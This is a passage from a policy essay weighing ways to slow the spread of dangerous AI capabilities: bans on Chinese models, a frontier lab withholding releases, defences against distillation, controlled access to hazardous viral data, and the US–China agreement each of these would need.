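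An American test would leave out the most capable open-weight models, which are Chinese. If the United States had blocked Thinking Machines' Inkling, a small group could have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3 instead.

Congress is considering limits on the use of Chinese models. Zhou reports that one bill, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using them, and that the Senate's draft defence budget would apply a similar ban to the military. Such bans could protect government systems, and might make open releases less profitable if enough American companies also avoided the models, but they would not stop a criminal who has a copy from using it.

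### Holding back strong models

A company can withhold its best model so that followers can't train their own models on its outputs or use it for engineering work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models on safety grounds. Amodei wrote that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the software that detects harmful requests (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has no fixed end, and Anthropic could extend it to pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

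Withholding a model reduces what followers can collect for distillation and forces them to use weaker agents for engineering. In the earlier example of a 12-month project that is 60% engineering, a follower whose agents made engineering twice as fast instead of five times as fast would finish 2.2 months later.

The delay also depends on what other companies sell. Suppose Anthropic withholds a model for a year, but a rival starts selling an equally good one after three months. Followers can then use the rival's model, so they wait only three months. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies held back together, the delay could last six to 12 months, until a Chinese developer matched them. It could be longer if Chinese developers rely on American models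 to train their own. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, losing that help entirely would delay them by another six to eight months.

A withheld model can still give its maker a great deal of power, because the company and any government it chooses to work with can use it for research. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic's public emphasis on safety is part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. Limits on internal use would partly answer these concerns. Anthropic has delayed full internal use of one model, according to another passage that Johnson quotes. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it has also given outside evaluators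 the same kind of access as employees and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic sets these limits itself and can change them.

Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. A model that can find weaknesses in software would help a hospital fix its systems as well as help a criminal attack them. Anthropic compromised by giving Mythos Preview first to selected organisations that maintain important software. This helps some defenders, but smaller ones have to wait for the repairs to reach them. Each new user is also another possible source of leaks, so the company has to weigh better defence against a greater risk that the model will be copied.

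### Access to hazardous biological data

The five control levels for biological data described earlier would restrict access to laboratory measurements, much as withholding a release restricts access to a model. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed the levels in 2026, when they had no legal force. Somebody would have to classify new data, vet researchers and run the secure computers. Research funders are the obvious candidates, because they can make the rules a condition of their grants.

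Governments already do something similar to protect privacy. Researchers who want certain human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health must apply to a committee, and since April 2025 the agency has barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries. A government could extend such a system to dangerous viral data instead of building a new one. But the existing system protects the people who gave the data, and officials would need different expertise to judge whether a measurement could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

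A country acting alone could usefully restrict the data its laboratories produce, because many measurements would be expensive to repeat. Its controls would weaken whenever a laboratory elsewhere published similar results. Countries other than China and the United States also have good virologists, so an agreement between those two would leave more gaps in controls on data than in controls on frontier models.

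### How many have to agree

| Measure | Who has to take part | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security for weights and methods | Each company that has them | A theft from the least secure company |
| Defences against distillation | All sellers of strong models | A careless provider, or an open-weight teacher |
| Withholding strong models for some months | The leading American companies | One of them selling a similar model |
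| Withholding strong models for years | American and Chinese developers | One open-weight release |
| Limits on publishing weights | The United States and China at least | One open-weight release |
| Access levels for biological data | Funders and laboratories in every country that does the research | One publication, or models that can predict the data |

A single company can improve its own security, which is worth doing whatever others decide. Its other choices gain a few months at most unless its rivals follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes they will, because companies compete for staff and customers who care about responsible practices. He also calls for legislation and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks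 making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary.

Such an agreement would be hard to reach. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that designing ways to verify a pause is the easier part, and that rival states are unlikely to commit to an institution that could make them lose a competitive advantage. An agreement not to publish models with certain dangerous abilities might be easier to reach than a general pause. Neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a pathogen, and both could keep developing models for themselves. Compliance would also be easier to check, because everyone can see a public release, while a training run can be secret. But Chinese companies use open releases to win customers abroad,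 and the two governments would have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous.

Without an agreement, one release can undo several controls at once. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot had to get past Anthropic's access restrictions, but people who download K3 don't. They don't need an account, so no company can check their identity, limit their use or ban them. They benefit from Moonshot's private data, secret methods and practice tasks, along with anything it copied from Fable. They can use K3 for engineering work, train other models on its answers and its reasoning, which nobody can hide from them, and train K3 itself on hazardous data that Moonshot left out. Even if Anthropic withdrew Fable and Moonshot stopped releasing models, neither could take back the downloaded copies of K3.
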